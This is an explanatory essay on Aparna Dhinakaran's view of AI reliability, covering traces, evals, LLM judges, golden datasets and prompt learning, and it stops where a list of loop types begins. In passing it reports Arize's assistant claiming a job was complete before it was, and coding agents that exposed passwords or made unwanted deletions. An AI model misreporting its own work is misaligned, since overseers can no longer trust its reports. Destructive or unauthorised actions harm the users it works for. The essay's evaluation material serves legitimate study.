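# Aparna Dhinakaran's view of AI reliability as an engineering and evaluation problem

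## Why does Dhinakaran treat reliability as an engineering problem?

Aparna Dhinakaran is a co-founder and the chief product officer of Arize AI, which makes software for recording and evaluating what AI systems do once people are using them. Since 2021 she has argued, in talks, interviews and articles, that engineers make an AI system reliable in much the way they do other software, by measuring how it behaves with real users, finding the cause of each failure, fixing it and measuring again. She began with models that set prices or score loan applicants, and now writes mostly about assistants built on language models.

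### The work behind the view

Dhinakaran studied electrical engineering and computer science at UC Berkeley, where one of her research projects was to prove that several vehicles would not collide. In 2021 she told Datacast, a podcast about careers in data, that the output of research is papers and proofs. During her internship at TubeMogul, an advertising software company, she worked on detecting click bots, programs that fake clicks on advertisements. Building the algorithms took about a month, but putting them into production, where real users would depend on them, took the rest of the summer.

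She then worked at Uber from 2016 to 2019, according to AI Engineer, a conference organiser. She joined the team building what became Michelangelo, the company's platform for storing and running machine-learning models. Models that had looked fine in development kept having problems after launch. Staff built dashboards and wrote one-off scripts to investigate, and data scientists pulled records from the live systems to find out when someone had last retrained a model, or whether a new data pipeline had disrupted it. Dhinakaran saw no machine-learning equivalent of products such as Datadog and PagerDuty, which alerted ordinary software teams when something broke.

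Somebody with the right records could find the causes of these failures, which probably explains much of her later confidence in finding and fixing them. She then entered a doctoral programme in computer vision at Cornell and began to study bias in models. In *Recap*, Arize's account of a 2021 talk, she recalled that she could not answer even basic questions about how well a model was performing, which had to be answered before questions about fairness. She and her brother Eswar started MonitorML, a monitoring company, and took it through the start-up programme Y Combinator in the summer of 2019. Jason Lopatecki, a founder of TubeMogul, had run into the same problems. He and Dhinakaran founded Arize in 2020, and Arize acquired MonitorML.

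### Her terms, in one example

Suppose a customer asks the assistant on a clothes shop's website for a waterproof jacket under $100 that will arrive by Friday. The assistant is an *agent*, an AI system that carries out a task by choosing and using tools over several steps. It searches the catalogue, checks the stock, gets dates from the delivery system and writes a reply. The customer orders the $90 jacket it recommends, but the jacket arrives on Monday.

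An engineer can learn only that something went wrong from the reply alone. A *trace* records every step the application took to handle that request, including the search terms it used and what each tool returned. The engineer might find in the trace that the agent never requested delivery dates, requested them with the wrong postcode, or received the right date and didn't use it. Each of these faults needs a different fix. *Observability* means recording enough about a running system to explain its behaviour.

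An *evaluation*, or eval, is a repeatable check that labels or scores some part of that behaviour. A few lines of code can compare the jacket's price with the customer's limit. But a person or another language model has to judge whether the reply was helpful. In *offline evaluation*, the shop's team runs these checks on a prepared set of examples, perhaps 200 typical requests with known good answers, usually before release. In *online evaluation*, the checks run continuously on traces from production, so a check on delivery dates could catch the late jacket even if the customer never complains.

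### Three claims

Dhinakaran's argument rests on three claims, which she made over five years. She made the oldest in 2021, when she told Datacast that a model is "done when the model is in the real world," not when somebody has built it. Data scientists develop a model on stored data that they have first prepared, for instance by turning categories into numbers and filling in missing values. Engineers must then reproduce all of this in real time and at scale, which can go wrong even if the model itself has no flaw. After launch, the incoming data may drift from the training data, so the team needs a quick way to notice and retrain. She said companies would never deliver machine learning as a routine part of their software unless they treated it as an engineering discipline.

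In the same interview she guessed that within two or three years no one would deploy a model and "fly blind". That was too hopeful. *Dynatrace Boosts Its AI Observability Portfolio With Arize Acquisition*, an August 2026 article in the trade publication CRN, still described businesses as often flying blind about their AI systems. By then, though, companies had moved on to agents, which can fail in many more ways than a pricing model.

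Her second claim, about agents, is that reliability is a property of the whole system, not of the model alone. She makes it in *You chose the best model. Why is your agent still failing?*, an article of 12 August 2026 written with Prukalpa Sankar of Atlan, a company that supplies AI systems with business definitions and data. They divide a company's AI system into three layers. The model does the reasoning. The context layer gives the agent the business's definitions, policies and trusted sources. The harness is the software that turns reasoning into action through search, tools, memory and permissions. In the shop, the delivery policy is part of the context, and the code that queries the delivery system is part of the harness. Public benchmarks test only the model, so every company has to test the other two layers itself. A strong model given last year's delivery policy will reason its way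 to the wrong date, and its fluent answer will make the mistake hard to spot.

Dhinakaran and Sankar support this with research in which results changed while the model stayed the same. Liu and colleagues showed in 2024 that a model's answers depend on where the relevant information appears in its input. A 2025 study found that conflicting context cut the accuracy of LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small open model, by 31 percent. SWE-agent, a coding agent, resolved more real software issues once its developers built an interface suited to it. Alyx, the assistant inside Arize's product, gained new abilities with each model upgrade but also failed in new ways, such as picking the wrong tool or reporting a job complete before it was.

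All this shows that a model's surroundings matter, but not how much of the trouble a better model would remove. The evidence on that question is more mixed. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, Willison (2026) interviewed two people who build Anthropic's coding agent. The team had cut the system prompt, the standing instructions that begin every session, by 80 percent for the newest models because the old instructions constrained them too much. Better models can therefore make part of a harness unnecessary. But the team also keeps a different system prompt for each model and needed many evals to shorten the prompt, which fits Dhinakaran's view that a model and its surroundings have to be tested together.

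Dhinakaran's third claim is that offline and online evals "each have their own place", as she said in *Evals Track Intro*, her session with Laurie Voss at the AI Engineer World's Fair on 1 July 2026. She focused on online evals, which she thinks show teams what is working and give them material for improvement. In *Recap*, in 2021, she had already recommended observability tools for finding problems both before and after deployment. In their article, she and Sankar write that a test set written before launch cannot anticipate every odd case, so confirmed failures from production should be added to the tests that the next version has to pass.

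In the July talk, she also said that Arize runs more than 100 million evals a month, and that the average team has about 12 evaluation jobs while the busiest have more than 3,800. These figures show that Arize's customers evaluate a great deal, but she gave no numbers on whether their products improved as a result.

### Bias and accountability

Dhinakaran comes closest to AI governance in her 2021 writing, some of which appeared in Forbes. In *The Chronicles of AI Ethics* (12 March 2021), she discusses the Apple Card, whose users noticed that it offered women smaller credit lines than men. Goldman Sachs, the bank behind the card, replied that a third party had vetted its algorithm and that gender was not an input. Dhinakaran thinks this defence overlooks how a model can learn the same pattern from other variables that correlate with gender or race. Removing the protected attribute mainly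 removes the team's ability to check for bias, and she suspects that some teams prefer this because it gives them "plausible deniability".

She also argues that users absorb the blame when a system errs, as a car's bonnet absorbs a crash. She borrows the researcher M. C. Elish's term for this, "moral crumple zone". If a partly self-driving car misses a stop sign, the driver is held responsible instead of the people who trained the model, even though the driver could not inspect it. She wants companies to accept that ethical validation is critical to their work, to give model builders the protected data they need to test for unequal outcomes, and to stop separating those builders from responsibility for the results. Finally, she recommends adopting tools such as machine-learning observability, which Arize sells.

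Measurement only partly settles whether a model is fair, as one of Dhinakaran's own examples shows. In *The Man, the Machine and the Black Box*, RE-WORK's write-up of the 2021 talk, she imagines a bank with 100 mortgage applications, 70 from men and 30 from women. One common definition of fairness, demographic parity, requires the bank to approve the same share of each group. At 50 percent, that means 35 men and 15 women. But if 35 of the men and 20 of the women were creditworthy, the bank would turn away five creditworthy women and no creditworthy men. Other definitions compare error rates, or test whether changing only the gender on a person's application would change the decision.

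An engineer can compute all of these and still not know which one the bank ought to satisfy. Dhinakaran called this a dilemma and left the choice to institutions. She said companies should write an ethical framework suited to their industry and give someone standing like a chief privacy officer's. In the essay she complains that society is far behind in turning its ethical principles for machine learning into law, but she proposes no particular law.

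### Do teams need formal evaluations?

Some teams have built successful AI products with little formal evaluation. In *Evals are the new PRD*, the podcast host Aakash said that product leaders on his show had built features "just on vibes", meaning they tried them and trusted their own judgement, and that these features had helped their companies reach valuations of $500 million to $1 billion. His guest Ankur Goyal, whose company Braintrust sells evaluation tools, replied that a vibe check is also an eval, but one that does not scale.

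The head of AgentOps, a start-up that raised money to sell evals, is much more critical of them. Writing as hacktrace, in *Evals are a scam. And we're being gaslit into believing they aren't*, he argues that most AI products need logging, quality assurance and taste. He says vendors offer generic scores for relevance or toxicity, but judging quality takes knowledge of the particular product, which no vendor has. Even experts may disagree about quality. He says that when an AI video company hires experienced editors to rank its output, they all disagree about what good editing is. His own team once had to find out whether simulated shoppers answered a survey as real people did. They settled the question with a standard statistical test, which they could have run in a spreadsheet.

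By the definition above, though, that survey comparison is an evaluation. The evaluations hacktrace rejects are generic, purchased ones, and Dhinakaran and Sankar likewise say that only a company's own team can evaluate its context and harness. Dhinakaran and hacktrace disagree about how systematic the work needs to be. In *Break It 'Til You Make It*, Dhinakaran (2025) set out to replace ad hoc testing of agents with tracing, systematic experiments on prompts and models, and checks at each level of an agent. Hacktrace thinks ad hoc testing is often fine and that customers will complain when it isn't.

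By July 2026, Claude Code was no longer a good example of a product that did without evals, though it had been the favourite one. Cat Wu of the Claude Code team told Willison that the team uses its own product every day and releases a feature to the public only after enough Anthropic employees have kept using it. She also described a growing collection of evals. The team adds code changes that caused incidents to a test set, runs the whole set before adopting a new model, and is writing checks for habits that annoy users, such as telling them to go to sleep.

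Daily use also works unusually well for coding tools, because their builders are their users and can quickly see whether the code runs. In *Eval Theatre*, a blog post on the dispute, Steve (2026) points out that doctors don't try out a clinical tool between patients. Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who teach a course on evals, argued in *Why AI evals are the hottest new skill for product builders* (Lenny's Newsletter, 2025) that a team's own use is not enough for most AI products. With the Apple Card, for example, users noticed the disparity only after launch, and an engineer trying out the card would have seen one credit limit and nothing wrong with it.

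Steve's own complaint is harder for Dhinakaran to answer. He writes that most serious AI products now have an evaluation suite, but many of those suites have never caught anything or changed a decision. Dhinakaran herself told Aakash, in *How to build a self-improving PM agent in Claude Code*, that a product manager who looks at traces and evals is probably already in the top 1 percent. If both are right, many companies have evals that hardly anyone reads, and the number of evals run per month is weak evidence of reliability.

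### Her commercial interest

Dhinakaran has a direct financial interest in the practice she recommends. The article with Sankar ends by inviting readers to contact both companies. The day after it appeared, Dynatrace (2026), which makes monitoring software, announced an agreement to buy Arize for $915 million. Goodwin (2026), the law firm that advised Dynatrace, said the price included about $815 million in cash and that Arize employees who joined Dynatrace would receive replacement equity awards. The purchase closed on 1 October 2026, and Dhinakaran stayed on as Arize's chief product officer.

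That interest matters most for her usage figures, which come from Arize's own customers, and for her repeated conclusion that companies need observability tools. It matters less for her advice to keep traces and study failures, which a team can follow with Phoenix, Arize's free open-source product, or without any Arize product. Hacktrace, a competitor, also considers logging worthwhile. *Improve Agentic Performance with Evals and Error Analysis, Part 1*, a letter in the newsletter of DeepLearning.AI, an education company with no monitoring product to sell, gives much the same advice. It compares studying errors to a musician practising the passages where they stumble. Neutral advice on choosing a tool is harder to find. Steve read several comparisons of evaluation products over the summer of 2026, all written by vendors, and each vendor's own product came out best.

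## How does she test whether an agent works?

Developers often choose a language model by its place on a public leaderboard, which ranks models by their scores on shared tests such as MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions. In *LLM Evals That Work IRL*, a talk to engineers, Dhinakaran (2024) called such tests model evals and said they help a team decide which model to use. A team building a product also needs task evals to answer the question "is the LLM application actually working". *AI Evals*, a guide on Hamel Husain's website, makes the same distinction between model benchmarks and product evals.

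Her talk included a case in which results on one test did not predict results on another. Arize's team hid a fact in a long document and asked two models to retrieve it, and OpenAI's GPT-4 did better than Anthropic's Claude 2.1. The team then asked the models to process what they retrieved, such as by rounding figures or converting dates, and GPT-4 did almost four times worse. Its results improved sharply when the team told it to explain itself before answering. Both models are long out of date, but a company that needed dates converted would have chosen the wrong one from the retrieval scores, and might then have blamed the model for a fault in the company's own prompt.

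### From one tool call to a whole conversation

Dhinakaran tests an agent at several levels, starting with its choice of tool. In the 2024 talk she showed a shopping assistant with a router, a component that identifies what the customer wants and picks the tool to handle it. When a customer asked about promotions on a Samsung phone, the router called product search instead of the tool for promotions and discounts. After a mistake like that, she said, "the rest of the entire execution branch is gonna be off".

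She separately checks the arguments, which are the values the agent passes to the tool, such as a price limit or a postcode. An agent looking for a waterproof jacket under $100 may rightly call product search but leave out the price limit, so it will get back jackets that cost more than $100. An engineer might fix a wrong choice of tool by rewriting the tools' descriptions, and a missing price limit by changing how the agent extracts details from the request.

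A tool can also fail at one of its own steps. For example, a tool that answers questions from a company's documents typically retrieves passages and then has a language model write an answer from them. Dhinakaran (2025), in *Ensure AI Agents Work*, recommends checking separately whether the passages were relevant and whether the answer was correct. If the passages were relevant but the answer was wrong, improving the search won't help.

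At the next level she looks at the agent's path, meaning the order and number of its steps. An agent that takes unnecessary steps costs more to run, and one that acts in the wrong order may reach a wrong answer. She wants the agent to converge, which means that over hundreds of runs of the same task it keeps finishing in about the same small number of steps, such as five or six. She has seen the same task take very different numbers of steps with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, so a team that changes models should measure this again. But a test that allows only one order would fail some good runs, because the shop's agent could check stock and delivery dates in either order.

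Finally, she evaluates the whole conversation, checking whether the agent keeps a consistent tone, answers every question and uses what the customer has already told it. If the customer gives a jacket size in the first message and the agent asks for it in the third, the mistake may not show when each reply is judged by itself. For voice assistants, she adds audio checks, such as whether the software transcribed the customer's speech accurately and whether the assistant's speech is clear.

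### Arize's own assistant

In her 2025 talk, *Break It 'Til You Make It*, Dhinakaran applied these checks to Arize's own assistant, which helps customers find out why their AI applications are performing badly. A planner sends each question down one of several paths, and she began by comparing them. Most seemed to work well, but answers to search questions were split "about half and half" between right and wrong, which she called "not that great".

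She then filtered for the incorrect search answers and opened one trace. The agent had called the right tool, but the call had failed the check on arguments. The explanation given was that the arguments did not match the parameters the tool required. The agent had also made its tool calls in the wrong order, according to another check. In a few minutes she had narrowed a weak area of the product down to a specific fault that an engineer could work on.

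Dhinakaran diagnosed a failure in the demonstration but did not show a repair, and she did not say how many questions the half-and-half result was based on. One trace is also not enough to show that wrong arguments caused most of the other failures. To learn that, the team would have to read a sample of those failures and count how many had wrong arguments as their cause.

For search, the assistant called several tools in turn, and small error rates compound over such a sequence. Suppose an agent takes six steps and each succeeds 95 percent of the time. If errors are independent and nothing corrects them, all six steps succeed about 74 percent of the time (0.95⁶). With twenty steps, the rate is about 36 percent. For a six-step task to succeed 95 percent of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.1 percent of the time.

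Real errors are rarely independent. The six-step task could succeed up to 95 percent of the time if the same requests fail at every step, but only 70 percent of the time if no request fails at more than one. An agent may also notice a bad result and try again. A team therefore can't calculate the reliability of the whole task from the scores of its steps, and has to measure both.

### Language models as judges

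Ordinary code can't easily tell whether a search query captures what the customer meant, and nobody can read every trace. For such questions Dhinakaran uses LLM-as-a-judge, in which one language model evaluates another's output against fixed criteria. For the shop's delivery dates, it would work like this:

1. The team writes the criteria and the permitted labels. A reply is "correct" if every delivery date in it matches the delivery system's record, and otherwise "incorrect".
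2. Software copies the customer's question, the agent's reply and the delivery record from the trace into a prompt that contains those criteria.
3. A language model reads the prompt and returns a label with a short explanation.
4. The software saves both with the trace, so that an engineer can later pull up all the incorrect replies.

Arize's *Evaluator Best Practices* recommends using a different model for the judge than for the agent, because models tend to overrate text that resembles their own.

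The labels in this example are categories, but many teams ask for a score instead. In the 2024 talk, Dhinakaran presented a test that had put her off scores. Arize's team took a correctly spelled passage, misspelled a growing share of its words and asked models to rate the errors. According to the written account, which Jolley co-authored, 0 meant no misspelled words and 10 meant that every word was misspelled. A document with about 80 percent of its text corrupted scored 10, and so did one with about 11 percent, which should have scored about 1. GPT-4 gave a 10 to every document with at least 10 percent corruption. Claude did slightly better, though it sometimes gave scores of 1 to 4 at 80 percent corruption. Mixtral, the smallest of the three models, came closest to the right scores.

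Dhinakaran concluded from this that teams should not rely on numerical scores alone, and the advice in the written account was not to use them in production at all. The test is a narrow basis for such broad advice. The models had to estimate a proportion, which a spell-checker could calculate exactly, and judging whether a reply is helpful is a different skill. Jolley and Dhinakaran also mention published research in which models did well at scoring translations.

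Arize repeated the test and published the results on 24 September 2025 in *Testing Binary vs Score Evals on the Latest Models*, by Dhinakaran and her colleague Sri Chavali. With newer models, including GPT-5-nano, they found somewhat more consistent scores, but the scores still bunched together over wide ranges of error. Yes-or-no labels and letter grades were steadier and closer to human labels, but lost finer distinctions. These models are now more than a year old, so the exact results may not hold for current ones.

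Arize still advises teams to prefer categories. If a team needs finer grades, Arize suggests asking several yes-or-no questions and combining the answers. Five questions give 32 possible combinations, but only six possible totals if the team counts the yeses.

Dhinakaran also concluded that a judge should explain its labels. She told her audience that this was the one thing to remember from the talk, because the label "incorrect" alone doesn't tell anyone what to fix. In the Samsung case, the explanation showed that the customer had asked about promotions and the agent had run a product search, so the engineer went straight to the router. Arize's *Evidence-Based Prompting Strategies for LLM-as-a-Judge*, which she co-wrote in 2025, adds that explanations can expose a bad judge, such as one that keeps marking answers down for being long. It recommends asking for the explanation before the label,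 though it reports that one controlled comparison found little difference.

The form of the reasoning may matter more than the order. *Rethinking LLM Judges* compared model judges with human graders on competition mathematics. Free-form reasoning often made the judges less consistent, while structured reasoning often brought their grades closer to the human ones. An explanation is also just more text from the same model. If the label is wrong, a fluent explanation can lead an engineer to look for a fault that doesn't exist, so it's best to check the explanation against the trace before relying on it.

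### How far can a team trust a judge?

Independent research supports using these judges with care, partly because the result depends on which judge a team picks. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) kept the answers fixed and changed only the judge, on four datasets. They tried Qwen3 models of increasing size and successive releases from the developer MiniMax. Only the step from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next one up brought a robust improvement. Stronger judges were less biased towards longer answers and less swayed by the order of the answers, but neither bias disappeared.

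Apollo Research (2026), an AI safety organisation, found similar differences in a setting closer to Dhinakaran's. Its researchers planted failures such as exposed passwords and unwanted deletions in records of coding agents' work, and had models score how serious the failures were. Across 2,904 records, some models were consistently harsher than others, with Gemini 2.5 Flash tending to give severe scores and Claude models milder ones. If a team sends an alert whenever the score passes 7, for example, changing the judge will change the number of alerts even if the agent behaves as before.

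The same judge can also give different verdicts on the same answer. Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, tested a chatbot for students and could not reproduce its own results with judges from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. The variation was large enough to hide the small gains that teams usually hope to detect. A panel of judges may help, but Qian, Sun and colleagues point out in *Who can we trust?* that the judges in existing panels are often treated as equally reliable when they are not.

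Judges also do worse on specialist work. Bhavsar, in *How to Set Up Evals with LLM-as-Judge*, written for the monitoring company Splunk, reports that strong judges agree with people more than 80 percent of the time on general tasks, about as often as people agree with each other. An off-the-shelf judge agrees with field experts only 64 to 68 percent of the time. Bhavsar blames missing context, and says rewording the prompt can move the same model's accuracy from 60 to 95 percent. Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, likewise found that the evaluation criteria were critical to a judge's reliability. This is encouraging for Dhinakaran's approach, because a team can improve the criteria.

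Even a judge that looks accurate can mislead a team when failures are rare. Suppose a team runs one on 100,000 traces, of which 2 percent are failures. If the judge catches 90 percent of the failures and wrongly flags 5 percent of the successes, it flags 1,800 failures and 4,900 successes, so most of its flags are wrong.

| | Flagged by the judge | Passed by the judge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |
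| Successes | 4,900 | 93,100 | 98,000 |
| Total | 6,700 | 93,300 | 100,000 |

The judge raises 6,700 alarms, but only 1,800 of them, about 27 percent, are real. It labels 94.9 percent of all traces correctly, while a judge that passed everything would score 98 percent. The team's dashboard would show a failure rate of 6.7 percent, more than three times the true one. If the team switched to a judge that wrongly flagged only 1 percent of successes, the reported rate would fall to about 2.8 percent, and the team might think the agent had improved when it had not.

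A team that knows its judge's error rates can correct the total:

true failure rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

Here that is (0.067 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05), or 2 percent. The team can't tell from this correction which of the 6,700 alarms are real, and the correction works only if the team has measured the two error rates on traces with known correct labels.

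### Checking the judge

Dhinakaran's remedy for unreliable judges is a golden dataset, a set of examples labeled by people. In the 2025 talk, she said that when an eval reports a failure, the eval itself may be at fault. She wants teams to run "two iterative loops", one to improve the agent's prompt and one to improve the judge's. In the second loop, the judge labels the same examples that people labeled, and the team studies the disagreements, rewrites the judge's prompt and tries again. The team has to keep refining the dataset because the application keeps changing.

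Arize suggests starting with 20 to 100 examples and giving the human labellers the same criteria as the judge. A sample that size is enough to find a confusing instruction, but too small to measure how well a judge detects rare failures. If 2 percent of traces are failures, 100 random traces contain about two. Arize's *How to measure human-LLM judge alignment*, a more careful guide from July 2026, estimates that it takes about 100 examples to measure a simple percentage to within 10 points. For the same precision on the share of failures a judge catches, the team would need about 100 failures, or some 5,000 random traces.

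It could collect known failures instead, but then false alarms would seem rarer than they are. On a set of 100 failures and 100 successes, the judge in the table would flag 90 failures and 5 successes, so 95 percent of its alarms would be real. In production, only 27 percent were real. The guide therefore suggests keeping one set with the natural mix of cases and another full of failures.

Arize's advice on when a judge is good enough is inconsistent. Its product includes an automatic routine that revises a judge until its agreement with human labels reaches what Arize calls the "ideal 75-85% range". The July guide warns against universal thresholds, and its reasons are convincing. It imagines 100 examples, 95 of them passes. One person finds all five failures and another passes everything, yet they agree on 95 percent of the examples. A statistic called Cohen's kappa allows for this by measuring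 how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Since the second person passes everything, chance agreement is also 95 percent, and kappa is zero. The guide recommends reporting kappa with the raw agreement and the errors of each type. It also recommends testing the finished judge on examples that nobody used to revise it, because the team may only have fitted the prompt to its golden dataset.

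All this assumes that the human labels are right, but experts don't always agree on them, sometimes because the criteria are vague. In Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge*, one designer takes "playful" to mean creative language and another takes it to mean bright colours. The word is just as ambiguous for a judge, and a better definition solves the problem.

Other disagreements remain under any definition, such as the one among the video editors hacktrace described. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, Husain starts by finding one principal expert and tests the judge against that person. As Willison (2024) summarised the advice, a single expert keeps the labels consistent, and gives a yes or no with a written critique instead of a score from 1 to 5. The judge then reflects one person's standard, and the golden dataset doesn't show whether anyone else would disagree with it.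 Arize prefers to use several labellers and keep their votes, so that a team can see whether its judge fails on clear cases or only on those where people also disagree.

Keeping the votes doesn't settle the contested cases. Suppose one manager at the clothes shop thinks the assistant should recommend the $90 jacket with a warning that it may arrive late, and another thinks it should recommend nothing that might miss Friday. Both understand the criteria and have read the trace. Someone at the shop has to choose a policy before there is a correct label for the judge to match.

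## How are failures in use turned into repairs?

Once a team has a judge it trusts, it can start repairing the failures the judge finds. Arize demonstrates a repair in a tutorial, using an agent that answers questions about companies and their executives. The agent is supposed to look up anything that may have changed and base its answer on the page it finds. In one production run, its web tool returned a page with almost no readable text. The agent didn't try another page but answered from what the model had learned in training, and the answer happened to be correct.

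Checking only the answer would have passed this run, but the same behaviour could produce a wrong answer about an executive who had just resigned. In *Observability shifts as AI agents reshape operations*, Weston (2026) quotes Dhinakaran as saying that evaluation is no longer just about "is it right or wrong" but about measuring the quality of responses.

### From a trace to a release

In the tutorial, an evaluator checked whether the agent had chosen the right tool and labelled the run incorrect. In several other runs, the agent had also answered from memory after a failed search, so an engineer could treat all these failures as one problem.

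The proposed repair is to instruct the agent to try another source and to say so when it finds nothing. Arize recommends putting some of this in code instead of in the agent's instructions. A model may not follow an instruction, but code can block an answer unless a search has succeeded.

Before releasing the change, the team saves the failed runs as a test set, noting the expected and forbidden behaviour. Arize suggests adding variations, such as blocked pages, irrelevant results and searches that time out. The set should also include pages that load normally, because an agent allowed to report failure may start giving up too soon. The team then runs the old and new versions on the whole set and compares their pass rates, cost and speed. It looks at every case that got worse, even if the average improved, and an engineer decides whether to release the change.

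A test set like this mostly contains failures the team already knows about. Datadog, a competitor of Arize, now also lets teams compare versions of an agent on real traffic, according to InfoQ's *Datadog Brings Production Experimentation to AI Agent Observability* (2026). This can expose problems missing from the test set, but some users will get the worse version.

After the release, the same evaluator keeps checking new traces. Finding out whether a rare fault is gone can take a while. If the fault affected 1 request in 1,000, an agent that still had it would have about a 61 percent chance of handling the next 500 requests without showing it (0.999⁵⁰⁰). Over 3,000 requests, that chance falls to 5 percent. Arize's tutorial explains the method but gives no scores for its research agent before and after the repair, so readers can't tell how well it worked.

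### Prompt learning

Much of the repair to the research agent was a new instruction. Dhinakaran has also tried to automate the writing of instructions, using a method Arize calls prompt learning. A language model rewrites an agent's instructions based on explanations of its failures, leaving the underlying model unchanged. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Prompt Learning*, Dhinakaran (2025) credited the idea to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and compared it to marking an exam. A student who scores 70 percent has to guess what to study unless written comments explain what they misunderstood. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model itself, typically uses only the score. She thinks it needs more data, time and specialist staff than most teams building agents can spare.

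She described an experiment with two coding agents, Claude Code and the open-source Cline. Arize tested them on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real bug reports and similar issues from open-source Python projects. SWE-bench chose fairly self-contained issues for this set and excluded any whose known solution changed more than one file. The experiment went like this:

1. The agent tried to fix each training issue with no added rules, and Arize ran the benchmark's tests on its code.
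2. A language model read the issue, the agent's code and the test results, and explained why the attempt had passed or failed.
3. Another model read these explanations together with the agent's existing instructions, and wrote a set of rules to add to them.
4. The agent tried again with the new rules.

The final set for Cline usually had 20 to 50 rules, according to Arize's *Optimizing Coding Agent Rules (./clinerules) for Improved Accuracy*. One rule required the agent to look for the root cause of a bug and avoid quick fixes that might hide errors.

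Dhinakaran's slides gave these shares of issues resolved:

| Agent | Before | After | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.00% | 45.19% | 5.19 |
| Cline with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.00% | 36.00% | 6.00 |
| Cline with GPT-4.1 | 18.67% | 34.00% | 15.33 |

The written report on Cline confirms that the 6-point gain was for Sonnet 4.5, but it was measured on the 150 training issues, which Arize had used to write the rules. On the other 150, the gain was 0.67 points, or one more issue resolved. Either the rules mostly captured peculiarities of the training issues, or the 6 points were partly chance. The 15-point gain for GPT-4.1 may also have been measured on the training issues, since Dhinakaran showed it beside the Sonnet figure.

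Arize's explanation is that Sonnet 4.5 was already near the ceiling on this benchmark. That is hard to accept, because Cline had left about two-thirds of the issues unresolved when using that model. The test may also have been easier than it looked. In the code for a related experiment, *Optimizing Coding Agent Prompts for Planning*, Arize shuffled the issues before dividing them, which can put issues from the same project in both halves. Arize's instructions for repeating the Cline experiment include recording both training and test accuracy each round, but Arize mentions only a "huge boost in training accuracy" from its example run.

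The Claude Code experiment was better designed, though the talk didn't make this clear. Dhinakaran said that her team had used 150 training examples and then rerun "the entire SWE-bench Lite", but no whole number of issues out of 150 or 300 comes to 45.19 percent. Arize explains in its written report that it took the training issues from six projects and the test issues from six others, so the two sets didn't overlap. The percentages fit 54 and then 61 issues out of 135, so the rules helped Claude Code resolve seven more issues from projects it had not trained on. However, more than half of the test issues came from a single project, the mathematics library SymPy, which accounts for 77 issues in SWE-bench Lite according to *RepoGraph* (2024).

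Seven issues is a small difference. For two independent runs of 135 issues each, the standard error of the difference, which measures how much chance typically moves it, is about 6 points:

√(0.40 × 0.60 ÷ 135 + 0.452 × 0.548 ÷ 135) ≈ 0.060

The gain of 5.19 points is smaller than that. But Claude Code attempted the same issues both times, so counting how many it gained and lost would be more informative. If it gained seven and lost none, chance is an unlikely explanation, since seven coin tosses all come up heads less than 1 percent of the time. If it gained 20 and lost 13, a result at least that good would happen by chance about 15 percent of the time. Arize didn't publish these counts. It also repeated the cycle until the score levelled off or reached a maximum. If the team chose the best round by its test score, some of the gain was luck.

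Arize ran another test on 114 issues from one project, Django, writing the rules from some and testing them on the rest. It reported a gain of 10.87 points and argued that a developer who works on one codebase every day would want rules fitted to it. That's a sensible goal, but the gain is consistent with solving five more issues out of 46, and the standard error for a sample that small is about 10 points.

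Even if the gains are real, they are harder to achieve in production. In the Cline experiment, the judge was given the test results and the correct fix for every issue. When a clothes shop's assistant gives a bad answer, the shop has neither until somebody works out the right answer.

Dhinakaran also reported that GEPA, a similar method, needed many more attempts than Arize's to improve a prompt, but she gave no counts. She attributed the difference to the care her team had put into its evals. The comparison used question-answering and fact-checking tasks, so it isn't evidence of how well prompt learning works for coding agents.

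A team can still try prompt learning with few resources, provided it sets aside enough cases to test the new rules. It should also test them again whenever it changes models, because rules that help one model may limit the next, as the Claude Code team found with its system prompt.

### Failures nobody thought to check for

These repairs all start with a failure that an eval has caught. In her July 2026 talk *The Future of Evals*, Dhinakaran argued that fixed evals miss too much. She cited Arize's assistant, Alyx, which began to forget context and get stuck in loops as it gained longer memory and the ability to build new screens for each user. The language-model judges her team had written missed some of these failures.

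Suppose the shop's assistant checks the stock of one jacket forty times before giving the correct delivery date. A judge that compares the date with the delivery record will pass the reply, because its instructions don't cover the stock checks. Dhinakaran's answer is agent-as-a-judge, in which an agent investigates the traces itself. In a June 2026 Arize post, she and Lopatecki describe how a team defines good behaviour for the agent, which then finds the relevant steps, classifies any problems and creates labels for later checks.

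She said most teams use code checks and language-model judges, and that in future they should also have agents that look for problems. Dividing the work this way makes sense because a loop is hard to anticipate but easy to detect once somebody knows about it. One of Arize's own agents went round the same loop 105 times in a single trace, which a few lines of code could have stopped. An agent's main advantage is finding the problem the first time. It can still be wrong, like any other judge, so someone has to check its findings against the traces.

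Arize has built this into a product called Signal, which reviews production traces on a schedule, groups similar failures and ranks them, with evidence and a likely cause for each. If a customer connects its code, an agent can also write a fix and open a pull request, which is a proposed code change. In *From Signal to PR*, Arize's launch post of July 2026, Dhinakaran and her co-authors stress that engineers review every change and decide what to release. Arize's scale, a hundred million evals a month or about 39 every second, helps explain the appeal of automating the investigation.

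Lopatecki (2026), in *From Signal to PR*, a conference talk with the same main title, described a run in which the assistant Alyx repeatedly called the tool that updates its to-do list until the run failed. Signal proposed a fix of one or two lines. He said larger fixes usually need a person to finish them, and people often still steer the investigation after its first step. When an audience member asked why they shouldn't just connect Claude Code to their traces and let it write the fixes, he replied that they should. He considered the hard part to be giving the agent well-designed tools for finding the right data. A team could therefore follow this part of Dhinakaran's approach without buying Signal.

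The two talks, the launch post and the tutorial give no measured results for Signal. They don't report how many of the problems it found were real, how many of its fixes engineers accepted or whether failures became rarer afterwards. Arize could measure all of these from its own use of the product. So far, the evidence for Signal consists of a few examples chosen by Arize, which sells it.

### Loops and the people who oversee them

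By mid-2026, engineers were using the word "loop" for many kinds of repeated, automated work. Dhinakaran and Laurie Voss sorted out the meanings in *What is a loop in AI engineering, anyway?* (10 July 2026). They distinguish four kinds:

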